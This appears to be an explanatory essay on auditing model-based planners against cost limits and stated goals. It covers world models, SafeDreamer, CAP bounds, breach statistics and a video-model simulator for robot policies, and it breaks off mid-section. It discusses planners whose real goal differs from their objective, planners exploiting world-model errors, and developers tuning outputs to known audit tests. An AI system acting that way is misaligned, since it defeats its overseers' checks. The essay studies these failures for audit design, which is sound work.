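# Auditing whether model-based planning systems stay within set limits and are open about their goals

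## What a model-based planner is and what an audit of one has to show

A model-based planning system is a program with a world model and a planner. The world model learns to predict the next state of the environment (and often a reward and a cost) from the current state and an action. The planner compares the predicted futures and chooses what to do. Researchers have built such systems to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. Whoever deploys one normally authorises it to do a task within limits, for instance to deliver parcels but keep off the cycle path. The task and limits together are the system's mandate. An audit gathers evidence on whether the system keeps to its mandate, or on what goal it is pursuing.

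Many learned controllers consist of a policy alone, a function that maps what the machine observes directly to an action. A planner makes predictions before it chooses an action, so an auditor can in principle look up what it predicted. How useful those predictions are as evidence depends on how the system computes them.

### The planning loop

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, described PlaNet, an early system that plans from camera images, in their case images of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker. At each time step PlaNet receives an image. One image rarely shows everything that matters (it does not show speed, or what stands behind a wall), so an encoder combines the history of observations and actions into a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues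 (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, the encoder $e$ turns the history $h_t$ into the latent state $z_t$:

$$z_t = e(h_t)$$

The world model takes the latent state and a possible action $a_t$ and gives a probability distribution over what comes next. Slightly shortened, it reads

$$p(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the cost at that step. If the program feeds the predicted state back in with another action, it gets the state after that, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a rollout.

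PlaNet's planner starts by drawing a batch of action sequences at random. It makes one rollout for each, adds up the predicted rewards, keeps the best sequences and draws a new batch clustered around them. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then takes a new image and searches again from scratch. This scheme is called model-predictive control. Replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating, since every new observation corrects the starting point, but it cannot undo an action already taken.

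Hafner and colleagues report that planning requires evaluating thousands of action sequences per time step. PlaNet can do this because it predicts rewards directly from latent states, without generating images of the futures it compares. As a result, the raw record of a plan is a list of vectors that no auditor can read unaided.

### Reward, cost and the cost limit

PlaNet ranks futures by reward alone. To express a limit, designers add a second number: the cost, which records a breach of a limit at a time step and which they keep separate from the reward. The mandate then fixes a cost limit $d$, and the planner has to solve a constrained problem over the next $H$ steps:

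$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} r_{t+i}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} c_{t+i}\Big] \le d$$

The planner searches for the actions with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. Both expectations come from the world model, so the planner keeps predicted cost within the limit, but real cost may still exceed it.

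Take a delivery robot on a university campus. Its mandate is to bring parcels to their addressees quickly and to stay off the cycle path except to cross it. The designers record a cost of 1 for every time step on the path and set the cost limit at 2 per trip, which is enough for one crossing. The robot compares three routes:

| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
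| Along the cycle path | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Through the courtyard, with one crossing | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Around the library | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The planner discards every route whose predicted cost exceeds 2. None does, so it chooses the route with the highest reward, and the robot spends six time steps on the cycle path, three times the limit. If the world model had predicted the correct cost of 6, the planner would have chosen the courtyard. The planner is not at fault, and its log contains a plan that complies with the mandate.

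The world model was wrong about one of the three routes, and the robot took that one. We should expect this from a search, because overestimating a route's cost only removes it from the list, whereas underestimating the cost makes a fast, forbidden route look admissible, and the planner then prefers it because it is fast. If the planner compares a thousand routes, one such error can be enough to make it choose a forbidden one. Wang and colleagues warn that good calibration on average does not establish good calibration on the plans the planner selects, which are the only ones carried out.

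Designers could subtract a penalty from the reward instead of using a separate cost, but a large enough reward would then outweigh the penalty for any breach. With the correct costs from the table and a penalty of 0.3 per time step on the path, the cycle path would still score higher than the courtyard, at 8.2 against 7.4.

The constrained form also has a weakness, because it limits only the average cost. A route with a cost of 0 on nine trips out of ten and 20 on the tenth has an expected cost of 2, so it meets a limit of 2. If the university wants no trip to exceed 2, the designers have to limit the cost of each trip. If it can tolerate rare exceptions, they can instead limit the probability of exceeding 2. An auditor who reads "the system meets its cost limit" needs to know whether the evidence shows this for the average, for every trip, or with a given probability.

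### Three uses of a world model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which developers use a world model, and an auditor finds different things to inspect in each.

The robot plans with its world model at deployment by comparing rollouts as it works. MuZero (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019) plans by searching ahead through learned hidden states, and TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, *TD-MPC2*, 2023) plans by optimising action sequences in the latent space. Models such as MuZero's learn only what helps the search and do not have to reconstruct what the system observes. A hazard that never affected the reward in training may therefore be missing from the latent state.

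Developers can also train a policy on experience generated by the world model, and Dreamer is the standard example. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes Dreamer's second version, in which one network chooses actions, another estimates long-run reward, and both learn entirely inside the world model. The trained policy can act without comparing rollouts, so there may be no plan to read at deployment, but it can still retain the world model's errors.

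Finally, a world model can test other systems by simulating situations or scoring their behaviour, without issuing any actions itself. Its results are useful evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the system under test and covers the conditions in which that system will operate. A test simulator trained on the delivery robot's own trips could easily share the robot's mistake about the cycle path.

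### Where a breach can start

A wrong predicted cost is only one reason the robot might end up on the path. Wang and colleagues divide the working life of a system with a world model into six stages, numbered S1 to S6. Each stage is a function, and a single neural network may perform several.

| Stage | What happens there | How the robot could end up on the cycle path |
|---|---|---|
| S1: data and observations | Training data and sensor readings come in | All the training trips took place before the university painted the path |
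| S2: state and memory | The encoder forms the latent state | The camera saw the edge of the path, but the latent state lost it once a parked van stood in the way |
| S3: dynamics and imagination | The world model predicts futures | The world model has seen wet ground but underestimates how far the robot slides on it |
| S4: evaluation and planning | The planner scores futures and picks one | Nobody entered the cycle path in the cost |
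| S5: action and control | Motors carry out the command | The brakes respond half a second late |
| S6: feedback and update | The system logs outcomes and learns from them | A safety override steered the robot away from the path, but the log kept the planner's original command, and the next version learned that this command was harmless |

Their rule is to attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and to treat the later stages as passing the error on. If the training trips took place before the cycle path existed, the failure belongs to S1, even though the wrong number appears in S3, the wrong ranking appears in S4 and the wheels touch the path in S5. A robot on a cycle path looks the same to a bystander in all six cases, so an auditor applying the rule needs observations, latent states, predictions for the routes the planner rejected, the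 commands, the motors' actions and the feedback log. Studies of real systems often lack these intermediate records, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, which leaves the cause undetermined.

A limit missing from the specification needs particular care because checking for wrong predictions does not reveal it. If the designers included the path in the cost but the world model mispredicts it, the robot's log shows a predicted cost of 1 and a recorded cost of 6, and the gap is plain after one trip. If nobody included the path, the predicted and recorded costs are both 0, even while the robot rides among the cyclists. More training data would not change this. Someone has to compare the cost function with the mandate to find what is missing. Zou (2026) makes the broader point in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety constraints and the definition of admissible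 behaviour often sit outside the world model, so better prediction does not by itself establish whether a system stays within acceptable bounds.

### Limits and goals

A robot with a complete cost function and accurate cost predictions can still pursue the wrong thing. Its objective, the quantity its designers wrote down for it to maximise, can differ from its goal, which is what its choices in fact promote. This can happen because the planner maximises the reward that its world model predicts, and the world model learned those predictions from examples. Suppose every delivery point in the training trips happened to have a green awning. A world model that predicts reward at green awnings would then give the same numbers throughout training as one that predicts reward at the addressee's door. When a café with a green awning opens, a robot using the first model starts taking parcels there,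 while still keeping off the cycle path as its cost function requires.

Examining the rest of the world model does not help either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) lists as an advantage of planning that a system can use the same model of its surroundings to optimise a different reward function without adaptation. An auditor could therefore verify every prediction about streets and doors and still not know where the robot is heading.

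An audit may support two claims: that the system keeps to its mandate under stated conditions, or that its goals are known and that what the system or its developer reports about them is true. Evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. The café robot respects its cost limit while its goal is wrong, and a robot whose goal is perfectly understood can still overrun the path because its brakes respond late. The claim about goals is more ambitious, and it matters mostly because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations a system was tested in and those it meets later. A hundred good trips on the old campus are weak evidence of how the robot will behave on the new one, unless the auditor also knows what goal its choices on those trips were promoting.

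Truthfulness is also partly easy and partly hard to check. If the robot's screen shows the courtyard route but the planner has selected the cycle path, anyone who can read the selected plan can catch the discrepancy. It is harder to tell whether the predicted reward tracks doors or awnings, because no log records this.

### What the auditor may look at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much access the auditor has to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can give the system inputs and observe its outputs. This is enough for behavioural tests, such as putting the robot in front of the cycle path and seeing where it goes. Grey-box access adds some internal information, which for a planner could be the predicted costs of the routes. White-box access covers the weights, the internal activations and the gradients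 (which show how a small change anywhere would alter the output), and the auditor may also train the system further. With this access, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a specified fact such as "cycle path ahead" from the activations, or use the gradients to search for scenes in which the predicted cost is far too low. Outside-the-box access covers the source code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

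Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and notes that the same black-box procedure works on systems with different internal designs. Casper and colleagues had argued earlier that year that black-box access is not enough, because there are too many possible inputs to cover, a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on them without fixing the flaw, and the auditor cannot study components separately. For planners, the last objection seems to me the strongest, since the difficulty in the campus example was telling a bad world model from a bad cost function.

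In this classification, white-box access does not include the documents. An auditor with all the weights of the robot's networks may still lack the written mandate, and without it cannot discover that somebody forgot the cycle path.

### From a test to an audit

Driving the robot past the cycle path fifty times is a test, but an audit requires more. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence" and for judging how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. The 2026 edition, which replaced it in May of that year, lists independence and an evidence-based approach among its principles. Both editions address how organisations manage their work, but the definition also applies easily to a planner.

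An audit begins with a stated claim, which should be specific enough to turn out false and should make clear what it leaves out. "The robot is safe" is too vague. "On the campus routes mapped in June, in dry weather, with software version 4, the robot's average cost per trip is at most 2" meets both requirements. Wang and colleagues also treat evaluation as the assessment of a specified claim, and they insist on specifying the level at which the claim applies. In their example, a world model makes well-calibrated forecasts of where pedestrians will be over the next three seconds. That result applies to the forecasts and does not establish that the planner keeps its distance from pedestrians.

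The audit checks whether the robot stayed within its cost limit, so the auditor needs a way to tell when the robot has incurred a cost. A camera above the path could provide that evidence. If the auditor relies on the robot's own map instead, and the path is missing from that map, the audit will repeat the error it was supposed to find.

Auditors can be more or less independent of what they audit. ISO distinguishes internal audits, audits by parties with an interest such as customers, and audits by independent organisations. Even internal auditors must not be responsible for the object they audit, according to *Audit*, a glossary page of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends audits by third parties with deep access to non-public information. It is about companies that develop the most capable general-purpose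 AI, and it lists "pursuing the wrong goal" among the causes of unintended behaviour that auditors should cover. It proposes four assurance levels, with the auditor relying less on the company's word at each higher level. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out material deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels not yet feasible.

The audit ends in a report, which under their proposal gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. (An auditor may also examine a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) Brundage and colleagues add that findings should state the conditions under which they are valid, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For the delivery robot, retraining the world model on the autumn's trips would make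 the June finding lapse, even if nobody had changed the planner or the cost limit.

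## Testing planners against a cost limit in simulation

Developers mostly use simulators to test whether a planner stays within a cost limit. In a simulator, a breach hurts nobody and the software records every cost. SafeDreamer, a 2023 system, is a useful case because its developers built it to keep cost close to zero and tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark.

### The benchmark and its limit

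*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of simulated robots and tasks. In the Goal tasks, a robot has to drive to a marked spot, which moves each time the robot arrives. In the Push tasks, it has to push a box to the spot, and in the Button tasks, it has to touch whichever button is lit. The simplest robot, Point, can only turn and drive forwards or backwards.

The robot incurs cost when it enters a hazard (a marked area of the floor), touches or shifts a fragile vase, or bumps into a pillar or a moving object. None of this lowers its reward. The usual cost limit is 25 per episode, and an episode in these tests lasts 1,000 time steps.

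Ji and colleagues tested 16 learning algorithms, none of which plans with a world model. They report reward as a fraction of the reward earned by PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and cost as a multiple of the limit. On PointGoal1, the easier of two Goal tasks discussed below, PPO's cost was 1.93 times the limit, or about 48 per episode. PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that penalizes cost, earned 0.47 of PPO's reward, and its cost was still 1.50 times the limit. PPO-Lag exceeded the limit on six of the 20 navigation tasks.

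A low cost means little without the reward, because a robot that never leaves its starting place meets any cost limit. On a Goal task for Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lag had a cost of 0.00 but earned only 5% of PPO's reward.

The benchmark also gives auditors a reason to record exactly which software they tested. Ji and colleagues compared their own implementation of PPO-Lag with an older one. On PointGoal1, the older one stayed within the cost limit with a cost of 0.77, while theirs exceeded it with a cost of 1.50.

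### How SafeDreamer trades reward against cost

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added cost prediction to the world model of the third version of Dreamer and lowered the limit from 25 to 2. It kept the limit above 0 because a learned cost model predicts a small positive cost even where the robot is perfectly safe, so a planner with a limit of 0 might reject every plan.

SafeDreamer comes in three variants, two of which plan as they act. At each step, the basic planner draws about 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and makes a rollout for each. It then scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode and admits a sequence only if the result is below the limit:

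$$\frac{\hat{C}_H}{H}\,L < d$$

Here $\hat{C}_H$ is the predicted cost over the horizon of $H = 15$ steps, $L$ is the length of the episode and $d$ is the cost limit. With $L = 1000$ and $d = 2$, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03, so a single confidently predicted breach excludes it. The planner then refines the best of the sequences that pass over six rounds, as PlaNet does.

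If too few sequences pass, the planner keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and acts anyway. It cannot stop and call for help. An auditor should count how often too few sequences pass, since on those steps the planner may use sequences that it predicts will exceed the limit.

The second planning variant adds a Lagrangian multiplier, a price per unit of cost that the system adjusts during training. The underlying problem is

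$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the way of choosing actions, $J^R$ its expected reward, $J^C$ its expected cost and $\lambda$ the multiplier. When the robot's real cost runs above the limit, the training program raises $\lambda$, and when cost falls, it lowers $\lambda$ again.

The campus robot's route depends on the multiplier $\lambda$. With correct costs, the cycle path scores $10 - 6\lambda$, the courtyard $8 - 2\lambda$ and the way around the library 5. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the cycle path scores highest, as it did with the fixed penalty. Between 0.5 and 1.5 the robot takes the courtyard, and above 1.5 it always goes around the library, which is safe but needlessly slow. A fixed penalty works only if the designers guess a number between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas a multiplier adjusted in response to recorded breaches can reach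 that range without a correct guess.

In SafeDreamer, this penalty also covers costs beyond the plan's 15 steps, because a separate network estimates long-run cost. The admission test alone would miss a hazard 20 steps away, since it only covers the steps in the plan.

The third variant trains a policy inside the world model, as Dreamer does, using the same kind of penalty. The policy reacts faster, but it produces no plans for the auditor to read at deployment. The cost limit affected the weights during training, so it is no longer a setting that someone can look up or change, and a stricter limit requires retraining.

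### What the tests of 2023 found

Huang and colleagues ran SafeDreamer on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks from camera images. They trained it five times per task and measured average reward and cost over ten episodes without further learning. Their best-known result is that SafeDreamer earned similar reward to LAMBDA, an earlier system that also learns a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. Both systems had a cost limit of 2, so the gap does not come from LAMBDA having a looser limit.

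That figure belongs to the policy variant, and so do the results from three other simulators:

| Simulator | What counts as cost | Comparison system | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or track fences | Reward 32.2, cost 56.36 | Reward 25.3, cost 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | Each step on which a wheel skids | Reward 775.1, cost 580.1 | Reward 763.1, cost 0.04 |
| MetaDrive | Each step in a collision or off the road | 72% arrivals, cost 14.1 | 100% arrivals, cost 2.2 |

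The comparison system is DreamerV3 in the first two rows and PPO with a penalty in its reward in the last. Avoiding cost reduced the reward by about a fifth in FormulaOne and by under 2% in Car-Racing. In MetaDrive, the car reached its destination on all ten test drives but averaged about two steps per drive in a collision or off the road. MetaDrive assigns a cost of 1 to either, so the average does not distinguish a crash from a wheel off the road. Training and testing also used the same road.

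The planning variants did better on some tasks and worse on others. On a Button task with moving obstacles, the basic planner earned more reward than the policy. On a Push task, the policy learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planners had difficulty discovering. Huang and colleagues also gave a planner the true simulator in place of a learned world model, but it still had trouble staying safe on the Button task. They attribute this to its short horizon and its lack of a long-run cost estimate. Even with perfect predictions for the next 15 steps, a planner could drive the robot into a position from which a later breach is hard to avoid.

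Another experiment is relevant to whether the latent state retains any information about hazards. Huang and colleagues removed the part of training that makes the latent state reproduce the camera image. The robot still learned to earn reward, but more slowly, and its cost no longer fell.

This was not a fully independent audit, since the developers tested their own system and four of the five also helped write the benchmark. They published the code and more than 80 trained models, so outsiders can repeat the tests. The results are now dated, and they come from small simulated robots with a cost function that someone had already specified correctly. Ji and colleagues caution that results from their benchmark may only partly carry over to complex real applications.

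### Why real cost can exceed predicted cost

SafeDreamer's admission test relies on predicted cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far the real cost can exceed it. Their method is called CAP, and the inequality behind it is

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \hat{J}_c(\pi) + \frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\hat{\rho}(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

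The left side is the real expected cost. On the right, the first term is the cost that the world model predicts, and the second is an allowance for the model's errors. Here $\hat{\rho}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the robot is predicted to spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the world model's error there, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less, and $\beta$ bounds the cost that may still follow. Errors matter only where the plan goes, so a world model can be very inaccurate about the far side of the campus without affecting a trip that stays on the near side.

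If the planner has to keep the whole right-hand side under the limit, the real cost stays under it too. But $u$ is hard to know. For a world with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues derive it from $n(s,a)$, the number of times the system has tried action $a$ in state $s$. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many trials halve it. They prove that, with this $u$, a plan that passes is safe in the real environment with any chosen probability below 1.

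The allowance required by the proof is often so large that no plan passes. CAP therefore multiplies a simpler estimate of uncertainty by a factor $\kappa$, which rises after an episode whose real cost exceeded the limit and falls otherwise. The proof does not cover this version, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In 100 random gridworlds of 8 by 8 squares, CAP never broke the limit during training, while the version without any allowance broke it most often. On a simulated runner with a speed limit, fewer than 2 of about 100 training episodes broke the limit.

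CAP did worse with camera images. In Car-Racing with a limit of 0, about 93 of 200 training episodes contained a skid, although three established algorithms without a world model did worse over the same number of steps. In this version, CAP measures uncertainty by the disagreement between several predictors trained on the same data. If none of that data includes the new cycle path, the predictors may all predict that the route is clear, and CAP would then add no allowance for uncertainty even though the robot needs one there.

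### What an average can hide

An average cost below the limit can hide violations in individual worlds. Ma and colleagues also tried fixed values of $\kappa$ in the gridworlds. Averaged over the 100 worlds, cost was below the limit from the second episode onwards, yet violations kept accumulating throughout training. A fixed allowance was too small for some worlds and too large for others, and the low costs where it was too large pulled the average down.

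A limit on the average also lets a single robot make rare, very costly trips, and whether an auditor notices them depends on the measure. Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, both have an average cost of exactly 2:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trip | 1, 2 or 3 (on 25%, 50% and 25% of trips) | 0 on 99% of trips, 200 on 1% |
| Average cost | 2 | 2 |
| Share of trips above 2 | 25% | 1% |
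| Average over the worst 1% of trips | 3 | 200 |

B looks far better if the auditor counts trips above the limit. Only the last row shows that B occasionally spends 200 time steps among the cyclists. That row gives the conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. A mandate that has to exclude rare severe breaches needs a limit on a measure like this.

A short test will probably miss B's rare bad trips. The probability that ten trips by B contain no bad one is $0.99^{10}$, about 90%. With a perfect record, B will look better than A to anyone comparing average costs. Huang and colleagues also averaged over ten episodes. Nothing suggests that SafeDreamer behaves like B, but a near-zero average over ten episodes could not rule it out.

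### Safety margins and stronger planners

A more recent study, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), counts the episodes that contain any breach instead of using an average. It uses PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, which has more hazards and counts touching a vase as a breach. The first breach ends the episode. The world model learned only from logged trips, so it could not correct its mistakes through practice.

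Younger's planners use a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard. They must stay a set margin away from the hazard, and each step of a plan may use up at most 5% of the remaining distance. Two of the planners draw random action sequences and refine the best, much as PlaNet does. The planner under study takes a plan from a small random search and improves it by successive convexification. It replaces the world model near the plan with a linear approximation, solves the simplified problem, and repeats this from the new plan. To roughly equalize computing time, the two random planners drew 128 times as many sequences as the initial search of the planner under study.

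On PointGoal1, widening the margin from zero to half a metre cut the share of episodes in which the new planner breached the limit from 57% to 7%. Its return (the total reward per episode) peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at half a metre. On the more crowded PointGoal2, breaches fell from 37% without a margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. A wider margin can make a planner less safe if it leaves no admissible plan near the current one. At half a metre, the planner reported this on 26% of steps and still had to act.

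The new planner's stronger optimisation did not clearly improve safety. In the main comparison, it breached the limit in 21% of episodes and the two random planners did so in 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all six world models trained for the 10-step horizon, the difference almost disappeared.

Younger tested whether the new planner, as the stronger optimiser, exploited errors in the world model by comparing the return predicted for each executed plan with the return the robot then received. For every planner the prediction was too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. For scale, the new planner's average return per episode on PointGoal1 was 1.30 in the main comparison. The new planner's predictions were too high by about as much as the random planners' were, and Younger concludes there is no evidence that it exploits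 the model more than they do.

This is only partly reassuring. Part of the excess arises because training deliberately fits the value estimate to the better outcomes in the data, which affects all planners alike. The robot also has only two controls, so random search already covers most of what it can do. And the measurement is of return, whereas an auditor of a cost limit wants the same comparison for cost. On PointGoal1, one of the random planners breached the limit in 18% of episodes with the small number of sequences and in 26% with the large number. That difference is about ten episodes in 120 and may be noise, but an increase is what one would expect if searching harder found more plans whose danger the model underestimates.

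The planners' records show that between 93% and 98% of each planner's breaches came soon after a plan that the model already predicted would violate the margin. In 720 episodes, the new planner had only 12 breaches without such a warning. Younger's system had no fallback for flagged steps, such as a safety filter that replaces those actions at run time.

About two thirds of the breaches happened in the first 300 of 1,000 steps. If a breach were equally likely at every step, a planner that breaches in a fifth to a quarter of episodes would have only about a third of its breaches by then. A plausible reason is that the planner breaches early in the harder layouts, so the episodes still running later are mostly the easy ones.

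### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a planner completes $n$ independent runs without a breach. If the true probability of a breach per run is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$. With 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%. A planner that breaches more often than that would have had a more than 95% chance of at least one breach in 300 runs. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs.

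Small tests support only weak conclusions. For ten runs without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so the ten successful MetaDrive drives are compatible with a car that fails to arrive on a quarter of its trips. Younger's 7% is two breaches in 30 episodes, and its 95% interval, calculated by Younger's method, runs from about 2% to 21%.

Runs are independent if, once the overall rate is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. Replaying one trip 300 times in a simulator without randomness gives 300 identical results and counts as one run. If the auditor uses ten maps with 30 trips each, and breaches depend mostly on the map, the evidence is closer to ten runs than to 300. For the same reason, 1,000 steps of one episode cannot replace many episodes, particularly if most breaches come early on difficult layouts. Younger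 treats all episodes that share a layout as one unit when comparing returns, to account for this dependence.

The bound also assumes that the tested trips are a random sample of the trips the robot will make, and that the software stays the same. On a new campus or after retraining, $p$ is a different number, and the old 300 clean runs don't bound it. A developer who fixes a breach and reruns the same 300 scenarios can show that the fix works on them, but they are no longer a random sample, so the new version needs fresh ones.

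### Searching for failures

Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If the robot breaches its limit in one situation out of 10,000, 300 random trips have only a 3% chance of including one. An automated search uses each result to choose the next test. It scores each simulated trip by how close the robot came to a breach, for instance by its smallest distance to a cyclist, then tests variations of the situations where it came closest. A planner searches over actions in much the same way, but this search varies the situation and looks for the worst outcome.

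For planners, the score can be more specific. An auditor who has the predicted costs can search for situations where the predicted cost is low but the simulator records a high one. In these situations the admission test lets a dangerous plan through, and the mismatch points to the world model as the source of the fault.

One confirmed failure refutes a claim such as "no trip exceeds a cost of 2", but no number of random trips without a failure can prove it. The search does not show how often the failure would occur in use, because it targets unusual situations. If the search finds no failure, the 3/n bound does not apply, because each test depended on the ones before it. The auditor can then report how many situations were tried and what the search was allowed to vary, but still needs a separate random sample to estimate a rate.

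The claim a search tests also depends on what the search can vary. Wang and colleagues distinguish failures that arise without an attacker, for instance from incomplete data, from failures that someone causes by manipulating the data or observations. A search over weather, parked vans and pedestrians looks for failures of the first kind. If it can also alter the camera image in ways no weather would, it tests resistance to tampering. A robot that fails only the second test may still count as keeping its limits on a campus where nobody interferes with it, provided that the mandate excludes tampering and the auditors state this in their report.

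## Using a learned world model as the test environment

Safety-Gymnasium is a hand-written simulator, so its record of a robot touching a vase is accurate. Nobody has written such a program for a table with a laptop, a pair of scissors and a person's hand on it. Each object would need its own model, and soft objects and people are hard to simulate. Some developers therefore use a learned world model as the simulator. It can imitate almost any scene but may be wrong about what happens there, so an auditor who relies on it has to check the simulator too.

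### Running a robot policy in generated video

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a simulator from Veo 2, a text-to-video model, and used it to test policies for a two-armed robot that works at a table. These policies act on camera images and a written instruction without planning, so the simulator is the only world model in the study.

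The team trained Veo 2 further on robot data so that it would respond to a robot's movements. The resulting simulator takes the current camera images and a sequence of future arm positions, and generates the video that should follow. It generates all four of the robot's camera views together, because a single view often misses part of the scene.

A test starts with one real image from each camera. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and outputs the next second of movement. The simulator generates the images that this movement would produce, the policy responds to those, and the loop continues for 8 seconds. A person then watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or failure. After the first images, the policy receives only generated ones, so an early simulator error affects everything that follows.

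### How the predictions compared with real trials

The main test used five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Eight versions of the policy attempted the tasks in the simulator and on real robots. Including the tests on altered scenes described below, the study ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

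The team compared predicted and real success rates with two measures. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) shows how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ranks all the policies correctly. Swapping two policies with almost equal real success rates adds little to the MMRV.

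On familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were lower.

For unfamiliar scenes, the team used an image generator to edit the starting image, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the scenes with real cloths, toys and objects. For the policy that had done best on familiar scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more and a new object most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, although the predicted success rates were again too low. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four points, one for each kind of change. With four points, unrelated, normally distributed numbers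 would reach a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time.

The videos also suggested why the policy failed with new objects. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

### A correct ranking with wrong breach rates

A simulator can do perfectly on both measures and still mislead an auditor who wants to know how often a robot breaches a limit. Suppose the university allows a breach on at most 5% of delivery trips, and compares two versions of its robot in a learned simulator:

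| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Real trips with a breach | 8% | 16% |
| Share of these breaches that the simulator reproduces | 25% | 25% |
| Simulated trips with a breach | 2% | 4% |
| Result in the simulator | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Result on the real campus | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The simulator correctly ranks A above B, so the MMRV is 0. If the university tested ten versions and every simulated rate were a quarter of the real one, the correlation would be exactly 1. The simulator is therefore good enough for choosing between A and B, but it leads to the wrong decision about whether either may drive.

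Real trials can correct the rates. Let $p$ be the real breach rate, $\hat{p}$ the simulated one, $s$ the share of real breaches that the simulator reproduces, and $f$ the share of harmless trips that it wrongly shows as breaches. Then

$$\hat{p} = s\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\hat{p}-f}{s-f}$$

With $s = 0.25$ and $f = 0$, a simulated rate of 2% corresponds to a real rate of 8%. To estimate $s$, the auditor has to run the same trips in the simulator and on the campus, and needs about 400 real trips by A to see 32 breaches. The estimate may not hold for B. If the simulator reproduced only 10% of B's breaches, B's simulated rate would be 1.6%, and B would look safer than A.

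The Veo simulator underestimates success, and it could underestimate breaches for the same reason. If a robot drops a cup too early in the generated video, it never carries the cup over the laptop, so the test could miss a breach that the real robot would commit.

### Safety tests in generated scenes

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke on a real robot. They wanted scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot carries out the task. A filter could reject an order that is dangerous in itself, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, without any simulation.

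The team generated pairs of an image and a request, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to select those that met three conditions: the scene contained a hazard, recognising it required both the image and the request, and some detail was unresolved. For example, the request might not specify which bottle to pick up or where to put it, an object might need a particular grip, or a person might be within the robot's reach.

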